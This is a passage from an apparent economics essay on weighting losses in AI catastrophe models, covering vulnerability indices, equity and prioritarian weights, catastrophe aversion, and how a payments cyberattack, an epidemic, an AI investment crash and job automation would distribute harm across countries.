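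Some analysts multiply expected damage by such a score. Enderami, Mazumder and Sutley (2022), in *Framework for Incorporating Community Social Vulnerability*, did this for hurricanes in Onslow County, North Carolina. They rated each neighbourhood from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of damage to homes, and from 1 to 5 for social impact, which they based on census data on ethnicity, home ownership, poverty, education, and age and disability. They multiplied the two ratings to get a risk score of up to 25.

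This method is easy to apply and explain. It can also identify neighbourhoods that a damage map would miss, as it did in Onslow County. But the numbers are only ranks, so they don't establish that the same damage is exactly five times as bad in the most vulnerable neighbourhoods as in the least vulnerable. The method also gives a neighbourhood where damage is certain but has little social impact the same score as one where damage is rare but catastrophic.

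Most indices also give each indicator the same weight everywhere, even though its importance can vary between countries. In the 2016 flood model, France could reduce its well-being losses by 10% by raising the share of poor people's income that comes from public transfers by 21 percentage points, but Sweden would need to raise it by 1,800 points, which is impossible. This is because poor people's property is much more fragile than other people's in France, but hardly more fragile in Sweden.

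Few vulnerability indices have been compared with what happened in later disasters. Blando (2026), in *Ranking the wrong places*, tested one that the Joint Research Centre publishes for every province-sized area in the European Union. The index has 49 components and is meant to help governments compare places before a disaster. For Italian floods between 2005 and 2024, Blando compared losses, relative to the size of the local economy, among provinces hit by the same flood. Blando adjusted for rainfall, buildings, population and income, and treated the remaining difference as a province's revealed vulnerability.

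The index had a rank correlation of 0.078, on a scale where 1 would mean that it put the provinces in exactly the right order and 0 that its order was unrelated to the right one. Simple measures from Italy's public flood hazard maps did better, and the number of firms in high-hazard areas scored 0.355. Chance may have raised that score a little, because it was the best of 84 measures Blando tried, but the counts of buildings and residents in those areas scored almost as well.

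The problem was mostly the weights. The index largely reflects economic development, which had almost no relationship with revealed vulnerability. In addition, 19 of its components have the same value for every Italian province. When Blando reweighted the same components using past losses in other provinces, the correlation rose to 0.487.

The loss data are noisy because Blando observed the typical province in only three floods, so even a perfect index could have reached a correlation of only about 0.74. Among the 36 provinces with at least four floods, the advantage of the new weights over the published ones narrowed to 0.138. But the published index also failed across 1,142 areas in Europe, with a correlation of −0.038, so the Italian result is unlikely to be a fluke.

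A more important limit of the test is that Blando measured how much damage a flood did, not how people fared afterwards. A social vulnerability index could fail to predict damage and still identify places where each euro of damage hurts people more. To show that it does, its defenders would need data on how people recover, such as their debt, illness or time without a home. Without that evidence, multiplying a loss by the index could make the total less accurate.

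### Counting the same vulnerability twice

Poor people often live in weaker buildings, so a damage model may already include part of what makes them vulnerable. Suppose a flood reaches two districts, each with $10 million worth of houses. The sturdy houses in one district lose 10% of their value, or $1 million, while the fragile houses in the other lose 20%, or $2 million. Suppose also that evidence from earlier floods shows that water of this depth does three times as much harm to people in the fragile district as in the sturdy one.

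The correct multiplier for the fragile district's $2 million loss is 3/2, or 1.5, because the damage estimate already includes a factor of two for the weak houses. This multiplier covers only what happens after the damage, such as families going into debt because they have no savings. An analyst who multiplies by three instead counts the weak houses twice and gets $6 million, six times the loss in the sturdy district.

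A model can include both kinds of vulnerability. If a family has a weak house and no savings, each makes a flood worse for them in a different way, so a model that included only the weak house would understate the harm. The analyst has to decide which step of the calculation each factor belongs to and use it only there.

Well-being losses already give more weight to consumption lost by poor households, so an analyst shouldn't apply a second weight for household income. Weighting by a country's average income is still legitimate, because the model doesn't compare countries. Middelanis and colleagues also estimate that 25.6 million people are in poverty at any time because of disasters. This estimate covers some of the same harm as the well-being loss, so it should be reported alongside that loss rather than added to it.

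If a model of an AI-assisted epidemic already predicts more deaths in countries with few hospital beds, multiplying those deaths by a score for poor health care would count the shortage twice. The score could still apply to survivors if the model doesn't include their long-term illness or medical debts.

### What an AI version would need

The World Bank models start with destroyed assets. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down payments for a month might destroy almost no assets, so these models would estimate a well-being loss near zero. A version for AI catastrophes would have to start one step later, with the income and services that people lose, and then account for how well different households could cope.

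| Input | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Household savings | Survey data by income group for all 132 countries in the 2025 model | How long savings would last if people couldn't reach their bank accounts |
| Public support | World Bank data for 85 of the 132 countries, with estimates for the rest | Whether payments would continue during a digital failure |
| Health-care capacity | National figures on access to health care, which the 2016 flood model used | How many extra patients hospitals could treat in an epidemic |
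| Dependence on digital services | Surveys of who uses digital payments | Which households and hospitals would stop functioning without digital systems |
| Offline alternatives | No input in the World Bank models | Access to cash, paper records, backup power and manual controls |

How much people use digital services is a poor guide to how much they depend on them. Two shopkeepers might both take payments by phone, but when the network fails, only the one who also keeps cash and knows the suppliers can still buy stock. Richer people use more digital services, but they may also have more alternatives, and a modeller would probably need new surveys to find out which effect is larger. Outside researchers also lack access to some existing inputs, including the data on poor people's exposure and housing, which the replication files for *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* list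 as not public.

Some assumptions would also have to change. The modellers assume that pensions, public transfers and money from relatives cushion victims' losses, because a local disaster barely affects the rest of the country. A catastrophe that hit a whole country, or many countries at once, would weaken all these sources of support together. This happened on a small scale in 2004, when Hurricane Ivan cost Grenada about 200% of its GDP and left little of the national economy to support the victims. The 2026 paper recommends mobile wallets as a way to deliver aid quickly, but an attack on digital payments could disable them when people needed the money.

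In the 2016 model, the economy also returns to its previous state once people have rebuilt. That makes sense for a flooded workshop, but not for a worker whose occupation disappears or a country that permanently loses an export industry to AI. Such a loss has no repair time N to enter in the formula for lost consumption, so the modeller would have to estimate how long people take to find other work and how much less they then earn.

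A first model of AI catastrophe losses could use existing data on savings and public support and try several values for the missing inputs. For a payment failure, it could compare a case in which most poor households can switch to cash with one in which few can. If the well-being loss hardly differed between the two, new surveys on access to cash would add little. If the loss differed several-fold, access to cash would be one of the first things to measure.

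## Extra weight for the worst off and for concentrated harm

Concentrated harm can mean that each victim loses most of what they have, that the losses fall on a single group or country, or that many people die in one event. An AI-run fraud that ruined 20,000 people scattered across the world by emptying their savings would be concentrated only in the first sense. A modeller who gives concentrated harm extra weight therefore has to say which of these meanings they are using.

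### When each victim loses a lot

Suppose people who each earn $60,000 a year, the reference income, lose $1 billion in total. The equity-weighted loss is $1 billion whether a million people lose $1,000 each or 20,000 people lose $50,000 each. This understates the harm, especially in the second case, because each dollar a person loses makes the next one more valuable to them.

To correct this, the analyst compares the victim's utility before and after the loss. The analyst then works out how many dollars, taken in small amounts from people on the same income, would do as much harm:

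equivalent small losses = y^η × [U(y) − U(y − x)]

Here y is the victim's income and x is the loss. At η = 1, the formula becomes y × ln(y / (y − x)). Someone with an income of $60,000 who loses $50,000 keeps a sixth of their income, so their loss counts as $60,000 × ln 6, or about $107,500. For 20,000 such people, the total is $2.15 billion.

| How people on $60,000 lose $1 billion | η = 1 ($ billion) | η = 1.4 ($ billion) | η = 2 ($ billion) |
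|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 each | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| $50,000 each | 2.15 | 3.1 | 6 |
| $59,000 each | 4.2 | 10.5 | 60 |
| $59,999 each | 11 | 201 | 60,000 |

For poorer victims, the correction multiplies the ordinary weight. At η = 1, people with incomes of $6,000 have a weight of 10 against the same reference income. If they lose $5,000 each, each dollar lost counts as $21.50.

These figures assume that the victims bear the whole loss in one year. If people who each lost $50,000 could borrow without interest and spread the cost over ten years, their combined loss of $1 billion would count as only $1.04 billion at η = 1. The analyst therefore also needs data on savings and credit, as the World Bank's modellers do.

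The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. When η is 1 or more, the loss grows without limit as the victim's remaining consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman based his 2009 "dismal theorem" on this property. If the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly enough as the losses get larger, the expected loss is infinite, and Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can't assess such risks. According to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), the debate that followed centred on the limitations of the utility function.

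The usual remedy is to assume that nobody's consumption falls below some floor, because relatives, charities or the state would at least feed them. With a floor of $1,000, the total in this example can't exceed $4.2 billion at η = 1. At η = 2, though, lowering the floor from $1,000 to $500 raises the maximum from $60 billion to about $120 billion, so a modeller who uses a high η should report results for several floors.

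Another remedy is to cap each person's loss at the value assigned to losing their life. With η = 2 and a VSL of $10 million, the formula implies that for someone used to $60,000 a year, living on a dollar a day for a year is about as bad as dying. Few people would agree. Economists estimate η from ordinary variation in income, so the formula probably isn't reliable for losses this far outside that range.

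### Priority for people who are badly off

Prioritarianism goes further than equity weighting, because it treats a gain in well-being itself as mattering more the worse off the person who receives it. Instead of adding up people's well-being, a prioritarian adds up a function of it:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

Each u is one person's well-being, and g rises more and more slowly as u increases. If g is the square root, raising a worse-off person's well-being by three units, from 1 to 4, adds as much to the total as raising a better-off person's by seven, from 9 to 16.

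Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2016) applied this idea in the climate model RICE in *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*. Their estimates differed substantially from those of the standard method, which adds up utility and discounts it for delay. But Adler and colleagues also dropped the discount on future well-being, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving priority to the worse off. In Bressler's calculations, which held the discount fixed, prioritarian weights roughly tripled the income-weighted SCC.

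One objection is that the method, unlike an ordinary equity weight, needs a zero point for well-being. Suppose that utility and g are both logarithmic. If well-being is zero at an income of $500, a dollar lost by someone on $6,000 counts 19 times as much as a dollar lost by someone on $60,000. If the zero is at $3,000, it counts 43 times as much. Without priority, the ratio is 10 in both cases. Nobody can observe the income at which well-being is zero, and this version of the formula is undefined for anyone below it.

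A deeper objection is that prioritarianism can recommend a policy that lowers everyone's expected well-being. Suppose a safeguard would give everyone a well-being of 50 for certain. Without it, each person has an even chance of 100 or 10, for an expected well-being of 55, so everyone would prefer to go without the safeguard. With the square root as g, the safeguard scores 7.1 per person and the gamble 6.6, so a prioritarian who applies g to the final outcomes would impose the safeguard.

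A prioritarian can reply that individuals prefer the gamble only because they don't know how it will turn out for them. If a million people face separate gambles, the planner knows that about half of them will end up at 10, and those people will have a complaint. This reply is much weaker when everybody wins or loses together, because nobody then gains at anyone else's expense. That might be the case with a technology that either enriches the whole population or ruins it.

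Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, traces the difficulty to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Anyone who cares about how well-being is distributed has to give up either a standard condition of rational choice or the principle that a policy is better if everyone prefers it. Fleurbaey proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be as good as that outcome's distribution if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels. In the example, the shared gamble scores 55, which is higher than the safeguard. If instead half the people always ended up at 100 and half at 10, the gamble would score about 43, which is lower than the safeguard.

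Other prioritarians apply g to each person's expected well-being, which respects everyone's preferences in both versions of the gamble. Their method has a different drawback, which is clearest in decisions about who should face a risk of death.

### Four lotteries with one expected death

Suppose two people are alike in every relevant way and a disaster will kill one of them on average. This could happen in several ways.

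| Lottery | Each person's risk of death | Number of deaths | Chance that both share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin picks who dies | 50% and 50% | Always 1 | 0% |
| Independent even risks | 50% and 50% | 0, 1 or 2, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25% | 50% |
| One named person dies | 100% and 0% | Always 1 | 0% |
| Both die or neither does | 50% and 50% | 0 or 2, with even chances | 100% |

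A catastrophe model that multiplies expected deaths by a VSL gives all four lotteries the same value. Someone who cares about more than the expected number of deaths will rank them, but the ranking depends on what else they care about.

- **Risk equity** favours spreading the risk of death evenly. It puts the named victim last and ranks the other three lotteries equally.
- **Catastrophe aversion** favours fewer very large events. It ranks the coin and the named victim equally at the top, then the independent risks, then the lottery in which both die or neither does.
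- **Equality of outcomes** favours people sharing the same fate. It puts "both or neither" first, then the independent risks, with the coin and the named victim last.

There are arguments for each ranking. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson imagines two patients, Annabelle and Beatrice, who each need the only available kidney to survive. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Annabelle. If g applies to final outcomes, prioritarianism can't explain this, because one person lives and one dies either way. Stefánsson argues that the reasons for helping people with low well-being also support helping people with low chances of survival.

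A believer in fair chances might toss the coin even if the toss wasted an hour that a nurse could have spent easing someone's pain, making the result slightly worse however the coin landed. Many philosophers think it is irrational to choose something that turns out worse in every case. Stefánsson rejects this principle, arguing that it can stop a planner from properly respecting people's preferences.

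Sharing a fate appeals to people mainly because it leaves fewer people bereaved. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's risk is the same however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, almost nobody in the family can be bereaved. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country could cope with losing one of them much better than with losing both.

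In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) suggests that the right concern depends on the harm. If contaminated food could kill people, an official might mainly want to avoid a mass poisoning. If it would only leave victims with huge medical bills, the official might care more about the gap between them and everyone else. For money, the correction for large losses already makes it worse to ruin a few people than to take a little from everyone. An analyst who also penalizes unequal outcomes would need a further reason, such as a prioritarian one.

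The two common versions of prioritarianism don't give extra weight to mass deaths, although prioritarianism is often taken to support it. Rheinberger and Treich show that both versions are neutral between a coin toss that decides which of two people dies and one that decides whether both die or neither does. Making the total sensitive to mass deaths means abandoning simple addition, and then the well-being of people whom a policy doesn't affect can change how the policy is judged.

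### Why fair risks can mean more deaths at once

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that risk equity and catastrophe aversion conflict. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, considered planners who judge a risk only by how many people it might kill. Let D(k) be the harm of k deaths, with D(0) = 0. To prefer independent even risks to a named victim, a planner needs

½ × D(1) + ¼ × D(2) < D(1)

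which simplifies to D(2) < 2 × D(1). Two deaths in one event must then be less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse planner thinks they are more than twice as bad, so no planner of this kind can have both attitudes.

In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, the economist Peter Fishburn (1984) examined a wider set of principles. He set out six axioms for a society of two people and identified the largest groups of them that could hold together. An axiom that favours common fates conflicts with one that favours avoiding catastrophes. A planner can use the results to see which combinations are consistent, but not to choose among them.

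Keeney's conflict depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, both face the same risk and only one can die, which satisfies both risk equity and catastrophe aversion. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) extended the analysis to linked risks and worked out when more equity still makes a situation more catastrophic.

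In a large population, the range of likely death tolls depends far more on how correlated the risks are than on how evenly they are spread. If a million people each have an independent 1% risk of death, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 9,600 and 10,400. If instead there is a 1% chance that all of them die together, each person's risk is still 1% and the expected number of deaths is still 10,000, but the worst case is a million deaths, 100 times the expected number. Spreading independent risks more evenly barely changes the total by comparison.

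Planners often don't know how risks are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, and its simplest example covers all four lotteries. Two people each face a 50% risk of death, and s is the chance that both die. The chance that neither dies is also s, and the chance of exactly one death is 1 − 2s. The coin corresponds to s = 0, independence to s = ¼, and "both or neither" to s = ½. A planner who knows only the individual risks can't rule out any value of s from 0 to ½. With a named victim, the planner knows that exactly one person will die.

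They proved that, for any number of people, one division of a fixed total risk is more equal than another if and only if it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows. Keeney's result requires the risks to be independent, but this one holds however the risks are linked.

Suppose three people have death risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the harm is the square of the number of deaths. If the risks are linked in the worst possible way, the expected harm is 2.9. Evening out the risks to 50% each raises this worst case to 4.5, because all three could die together half of the time. The best-case expected harm is 2.5 either way. A planner who judges policies by their worst case would therefore prefer the unequal risks.

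This applies to AI because many institutions may use the same model. If 100 hospitals rely on copies of one system for dosing decisions, a single flaw could cause errors in all of them, and nobody may know how likely that is. Exposing a few hospitals' patients to all of the risk would reduce the uncertainty, but it would be perverse. The hospitals could use several unrelated systems, which would limit the worst case while keeping patients' risks equal. Blanchet and colleagues allow for every possible link between risks, so their worst case may be too pessimistic for a planner who knows that some of the systems are unrelated. They suggest studying such partial knowledge next.

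### What surveys find

Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, which is a preference for the riskier of two spreads of deaths with the same expected number. Three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. By contrast, many experts have assumed that the public is catastrophe-averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, severe ones.

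In one survey, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. About 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. A Swedish study found that the public would rather prevent frequent accidents with one death each than rare ones with many. Public administrators were evenly split, with about 40% on each side.

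The wording of the question can reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. When the outcomes were worded as deaths, 22% of respondents chose the certain result, compared with 72% when they were worded as lives saved. In a later version that gave both wordings, 43% chose it.

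The main early evidence for catastrophe aversion came from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person for certain or to expose everyone in a group to a small independent risk. When the group had 100 members, 100 of 118 respondents chose the certain loss. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents chose the shared risk.

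Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is also weaker than the count suggests. In one study, a health officer has a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% risk of death, while larger doses for half of them would lower that half's risk to 5% and raise the others' to 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths varies more with equal doses, but the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths compared with 2.96 for unequal doses. The participants were almost certainly choosing the option they thought was fairer, and their answers about which one was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

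Most of the surveys concern events with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all use hypothetical scenarios. Researchers often summarise the answers by giving an event with d deaths a harm of d^γ, where a γ above 1 means catastrophe aversion. In a survey on road accidents, Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 separate deaths. With the same γ, a million deaths in an AI-assisted epidemic would count as only about 110,000, a conclusion that a survey about road safety does not justify.

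People may also fail to grasp large numbers, which psychologists call numbing. It would make a thousand deaths feel less than ten times as bad as a hundred, even to people who don't believe they are. Dread seems to have the opposite effect, making people more averse to catastrophes. A Japanese-led survey on power generation found such aversion for nuclear accidents. An AI catastrophe might provoke similar dread, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that its victims matter more.

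The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a better argument for extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million Americans die with the certain death of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein thinks the first is worse, because losing two-thirds of the population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. Hospitals, food supplies and government would presumably fail, and many survivors would suffer or die. A model should include those later losses where possible. If it does, raising γ above 1 to represent them would count them twice.

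Some European regulators already apply catastrophe aversion by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen. On a common chart, the limit is a straight line whose slope corresponds to γ. With a slope of 2, the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least 100 people is one-hundredth of that for accidents that kill at least 10. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. Applying a slope of 2 to AI risks would be especially arbitrary, because one event that kills a million people would count as much as a trillion events that each kill one person.

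### Losing a whole community

Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic could kill either all 10,000 inhabitants of a small island state or 10,000 people scattered across a country of 100 million. Many people would think it worse to lose the island's population. They can point to losses that the death toll leaves out, such as a language that nobody else speaks, a legal system and a way of life. If some islanders survived, they would also have lost the neighbours, doctors and officials who would normally help them recover.

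But 10,000 deaths scattered across a large country could leave tens of thousands of people bereaved, whereas few close relatives are left to grieve when a whole community dies. It is also hard to justify giving the scattered deaths less weight just because the victims belonged to a large country.

A modeller could give extra weight according to the share of a group that dies, for example

weighted deaths = d × (1 + d/n)

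where n is the size of the group and d the number of its members who die. The island's 10,000 deaths would then count as 20,000, and the scattered deaths as 10,001. But if the modeller treated the island as part of a region of one million people, its deaths would count as only 10,100. The result depends on where someone draws the boundary, and most people belong to several groups at once. A government could make a disaster look worse by dividing its population into smaller ones.

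Sharing risk fairly between communities is also different from protecting them. In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) imagine a hurricane that might destroy one of two cities of equal size. Each city faces a 10% risk, and the government can either remove the risk to one or halve the risk to both. Halving both is fairer, and Gajdos and colleagues prefer it. But the chance of losing a whole city is 10% under either policy, so the fairer one is no better at preventing the loss of a community.

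Protecting a community can even require exposing its members to unequal risks. Blanchet and colleagues consider a group that survives as long as one of its members does, such as an endangered species. Suppose the last speakers of a language live in two towns, and the government can either protect one town completely or leave each with a 50% risk of destruction. Protecting one town guarantees that the language survives. With equal risks, the chance of losing it could be as high as 50%, if the same event would destroy both towns. The residents of the unprotected town could fairly object that the government had sacrificed them to save the language.

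For these reasons, it is better to list the additional losses from a community's destruction than to give its members' deaths extra weight. The analyst could count each death equally and report separately that a state, a language or a system of government would disappear. Survivors' worse prospects belong in the estimate of their lost well-being. If readers think the end of a state is as bad as 5,000 more deaths, they can add that number themselves, and others can see that they have done so.

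The same advice applies to humanity, the largest community. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $336 quadrillion, multiplying 12 billion people by a VSL of $28 million. He chose a VSL well above the usual American figure to reflect the horror of extinction. With a VSL of $8 million, which US regulators were using around 2015, the deaths alone would come to $96 quadrillion. The other $240 quadrillion is Posner's judgement about extinction, which his total does not show separately.

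## Where AI catastrophe losses would fall

Equity weighting can change how AI scenarios compare only if the scenarios divide losses differently between rich and poor people. If a cyberattack and an epidemic both hit rich and poor people in the same proportions, income weights would multiply both totals by the same factor. The evidence on who would be hit varies by scenario. Researchers have estimated losses by country for at least one large cyberattack, and they have death records from earlier pandemics. Claims about who would be harmed by wars, repression and AI systems that escape human control rest mostly on arguments.

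### A cyberattack on payments

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that an attack that disabled a major payments system and disrupted businesses around the world would cost $3.5 trillion in lost GDP over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). They modelled three versions, with losses from $2.2 trillion in the mildest to $16 trillion in the most extreme, and gave them probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. The $3.5 trillion is roughly the average loss if one of the three occurs, calculated by dividing the expected loss of $140 billion by their combined probability of 3.94%.

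Lloyd's describes these as probabilities over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32% its probability in a single year. Anyone using the scenario in a catastrophe model would need to find out which is right, because the average annual loss is $28 billion if the probabilities cover five years and $140 billion if they cover one.

The United States, China and Japan have the largest losses. The last two columns of the table use approximate 2023 population and GDP figures.

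| Place | Loss over five years ($ billion) | Loss per person ($) | Loss as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,100 | 3,300 | 4.0% |
| China | 470 | 330 | 2.6% |
| Japan | 200 | 1,600 | 4.8% |
| Africa | 42 | 28 | 1.5% |
| World | 3,500 | 430 | 3.3% |

The average African loses less than half as much as the average American, even as a share of income. The true gap may be smaller, since Lloyd's included only 107 countries and its African total may omit some of the continent's countries.

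Africa has about 18% of the world's people but only 1.2% of the losses. Most of that difference comes from measuring losses in GDP, because a country that produces little has little output to lose, and Africa produces less than 3% of world output. The rest comes from assumptions about how much each economy depends on the payments system, which roughly halve Africa's share of the losses. Lloyd's explains in *Counting the economic cost* that service economies typically rely more on information technology than economies dominated by farming or heavy manufacturing. The modellers also considered each country's e-commerce and the productivity of its financial sector.

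That is a sensible way to estimate lost output, but it could miss a lot of hardship. Many Kenyans pay and save through M-Pesa, a mobile money service that works without a bank account. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a review of development research, reports that access to M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped households keep up their spending during shocks. If an attack disabled a service like this, world GDP would barely change, and a measure of e-commerce might reflect little of poor households' dependence on it.

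Recovery could also take longer in poorer countries. Lloyd's expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year, but a country with few security engineers might have to wait while foreign specialists repair systems for richer customers.

The scenario is three years old and not specifically about AI. Lloyd's considered it extreme partly because most payment companies run their own software and may share few weak points, so a successful attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. AI makes that less reassuring. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI speeds up both the discovery of vulnerabilities and the attacks that exploit them. This mostly affects how likely such an attack is. It could also change where the losses fall, if automation makes it worthwhile for criminals to attack thousands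 of small, poorly defended banks, but that is conjecture.

### Epidemics

About 84% of the world's people live in low-income and middle-income countries, so an AI-assisted epidemic that spread worldwide would probably kill far more people there than in rich countries. It is harder to know whether each person there would also face a higher risk.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that gaps in health care and biosecurity leave countries in the Global South (a loose term for most of the world's poorer countries) particularly vulnerable to both natural and man-made outbreaks. NTI assessed 141 of these countries and found that only 27% had a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. Rich countries' strategies are only slightly better. According to NTI, those that mention biosecurity at all mainly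 cover reporting requirements and plans to assess the risks.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is the usual historical guide to where losses would fall. In 2006 Christopher Murray and colleagues used death records from the pandemic to show that the share of the population killed varied more than 30-fold between places, and that income explained much of the difference. They applied the same relationship to the world of 2004 and estimated that a similar virus would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Since those countries had roughly five-sixths of the world's population, a person there would have been about five times as likely to die as a person in a rich country.

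COVID-19 did not follow this pattern. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years.

| Country group | Share of excess deaths | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4% | 9% |
| Lower-middle income | 53% | 43% |
| Upper-middle income | 28% | 32% |
| High income | 15% | 16% |

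The risk per person was highest in lower-middle-income countries, but the differences were much smaller than in Murray's projection, and the poorest countries appear to have had the lowest risk. Age explains a lot of this, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and poor countries have young populations. But at any age, an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as one in a rich country, according to a 2022 review by Andrew Levin and colleagues. The figure for low-income countries is the least certain, because few of them register most of their deaths and statisticians had to estimate the rest with models.

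Nobody knows which ages a new pathogen would kill most, so the two pandemics are best treated as the ends of a range. A modeller could run one version where everyone faces the same risk and another where people in developing countries face five times the risk of people in rich countries.

Even that range might be too narrow for a deliberate attack. An attacker might target a rich city, and if authorities contained the outbreak quickly, most of the dead would be people who lived nearby. Good hospitals would also be less of an advantage against an untreatable disease. Rich countries' advantage would grow again once a vaccine existed, because they would probably get it first. Rethink Priorities expects AI to speed up vaccine development, but points out that countries would still need trained health workers and working supply chains to use the vaccines.

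### A crash in AI investments

AI could also cause large financial losses if it disappoints investors. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) examines 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which AI companies finance one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one of the main recipients ran into trouble, its investors could lose both the value of their shares and the revenue they expected from it. Georgieva adds that the largest cloud-computing companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years.

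The first losses would fall on people who own AI shares and bonds, who are mostly well off. Some would live outside the United States. Georgieva notes that investors hold AI assets across borders and that "the losses could spread around the world". The countries that supply the hardware would also lose sales. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for computer chips and other AI equipment, so a fall in their spending could hurt factories in many other countries.

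Losses would mostly reach poorer people later and less directly. The IMF observed in April 2026 that emerging markets react more strongly to changes in investors' willingness to take risks, because they depend on volatile flows of foreign money. If investors sold risky assets everywhere after an AI crash, an emerging country's currency could fall and its government could struggle to borrow. Someone who had never owned a share might then lose a job or pay more for imported food.

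This makes it hard to say who would bear most of the harm. The first losses are easy to see in share prices, which overstate the damage because a fall in a company's market value doesn't destroy its buildings or computers. The later losses are real reductions in what people earn and consume, and their size depends on how governments and central banks respond. A model that stopped at share prices would place most of the loss in rich countries, whatever happened afterwards.

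### Jobs exposed to AI

About 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI, according to Georgieva. Kurtenbach quotes her explanation that the 40% covers jobs "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", so it is not a forecast of unemployment. A doctor who diagnoses patients faster with AI and a translator who loses all their clients to it both have exposed jobs.

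The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) explains how researchers produce such figures. They break each occupation into tasks, ask experts or a language model to what extent AI could do or assist with each task, and combine the answers into a score for the occupation. The scores don't measure whether employers have adopted AI or account for new tasks that AI creates, and they go out of date as AI improves.

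AI use differs between countries far more than exposure to AI does. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank calculates that internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use it, although exposure was only three times as high.

Estimates that separate the jobs AI threatens from those it could improve are more useful for a model of losses. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive, which are 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in low- and middle-income countries.

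Rich countries have roughly 600 million workers, and the rest of the world has nearly 3 billion. By the World Bank's percentages, about 85 million jobs are at risk in rich countries and about 130 million elsewhere. A worker in a rich country is therefore more likely to lose a job, but most of those who lose one could still be in poorer countries. Workers in poorer countries would probably also suffer more from losing the same share of their income, because social insurance in developing countries generally covers few people.

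There is little sign of catastrophe so far. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on overall employment, although employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the most exposed sectors. These findings are compatible, since some occupations can shrink while total employment holds up. But few firms in poor countries used AI for more than simple tasks during this period, so the findings are weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

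Exposure scores could also miss workers who lose their jobs because of automation elsewhere. A garment worker in Bangladesh has a low score because chatbots can't do manual work, but could still lose the job if robots made it cheaper to produce shirts in Germany. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, worry about this because many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour to attract foreign business. Call centres are already vulnerable, and the wider outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines alone. Rethink Priorities makes a similar argument about manufacturing, which has been the most reliable way for poor countries to catch up with rich ones. A country that never industrialised because of AI might lose more than any other in the long run, but nobody could observe or insure the loss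 because it would be growth that never happened.

### War and repression

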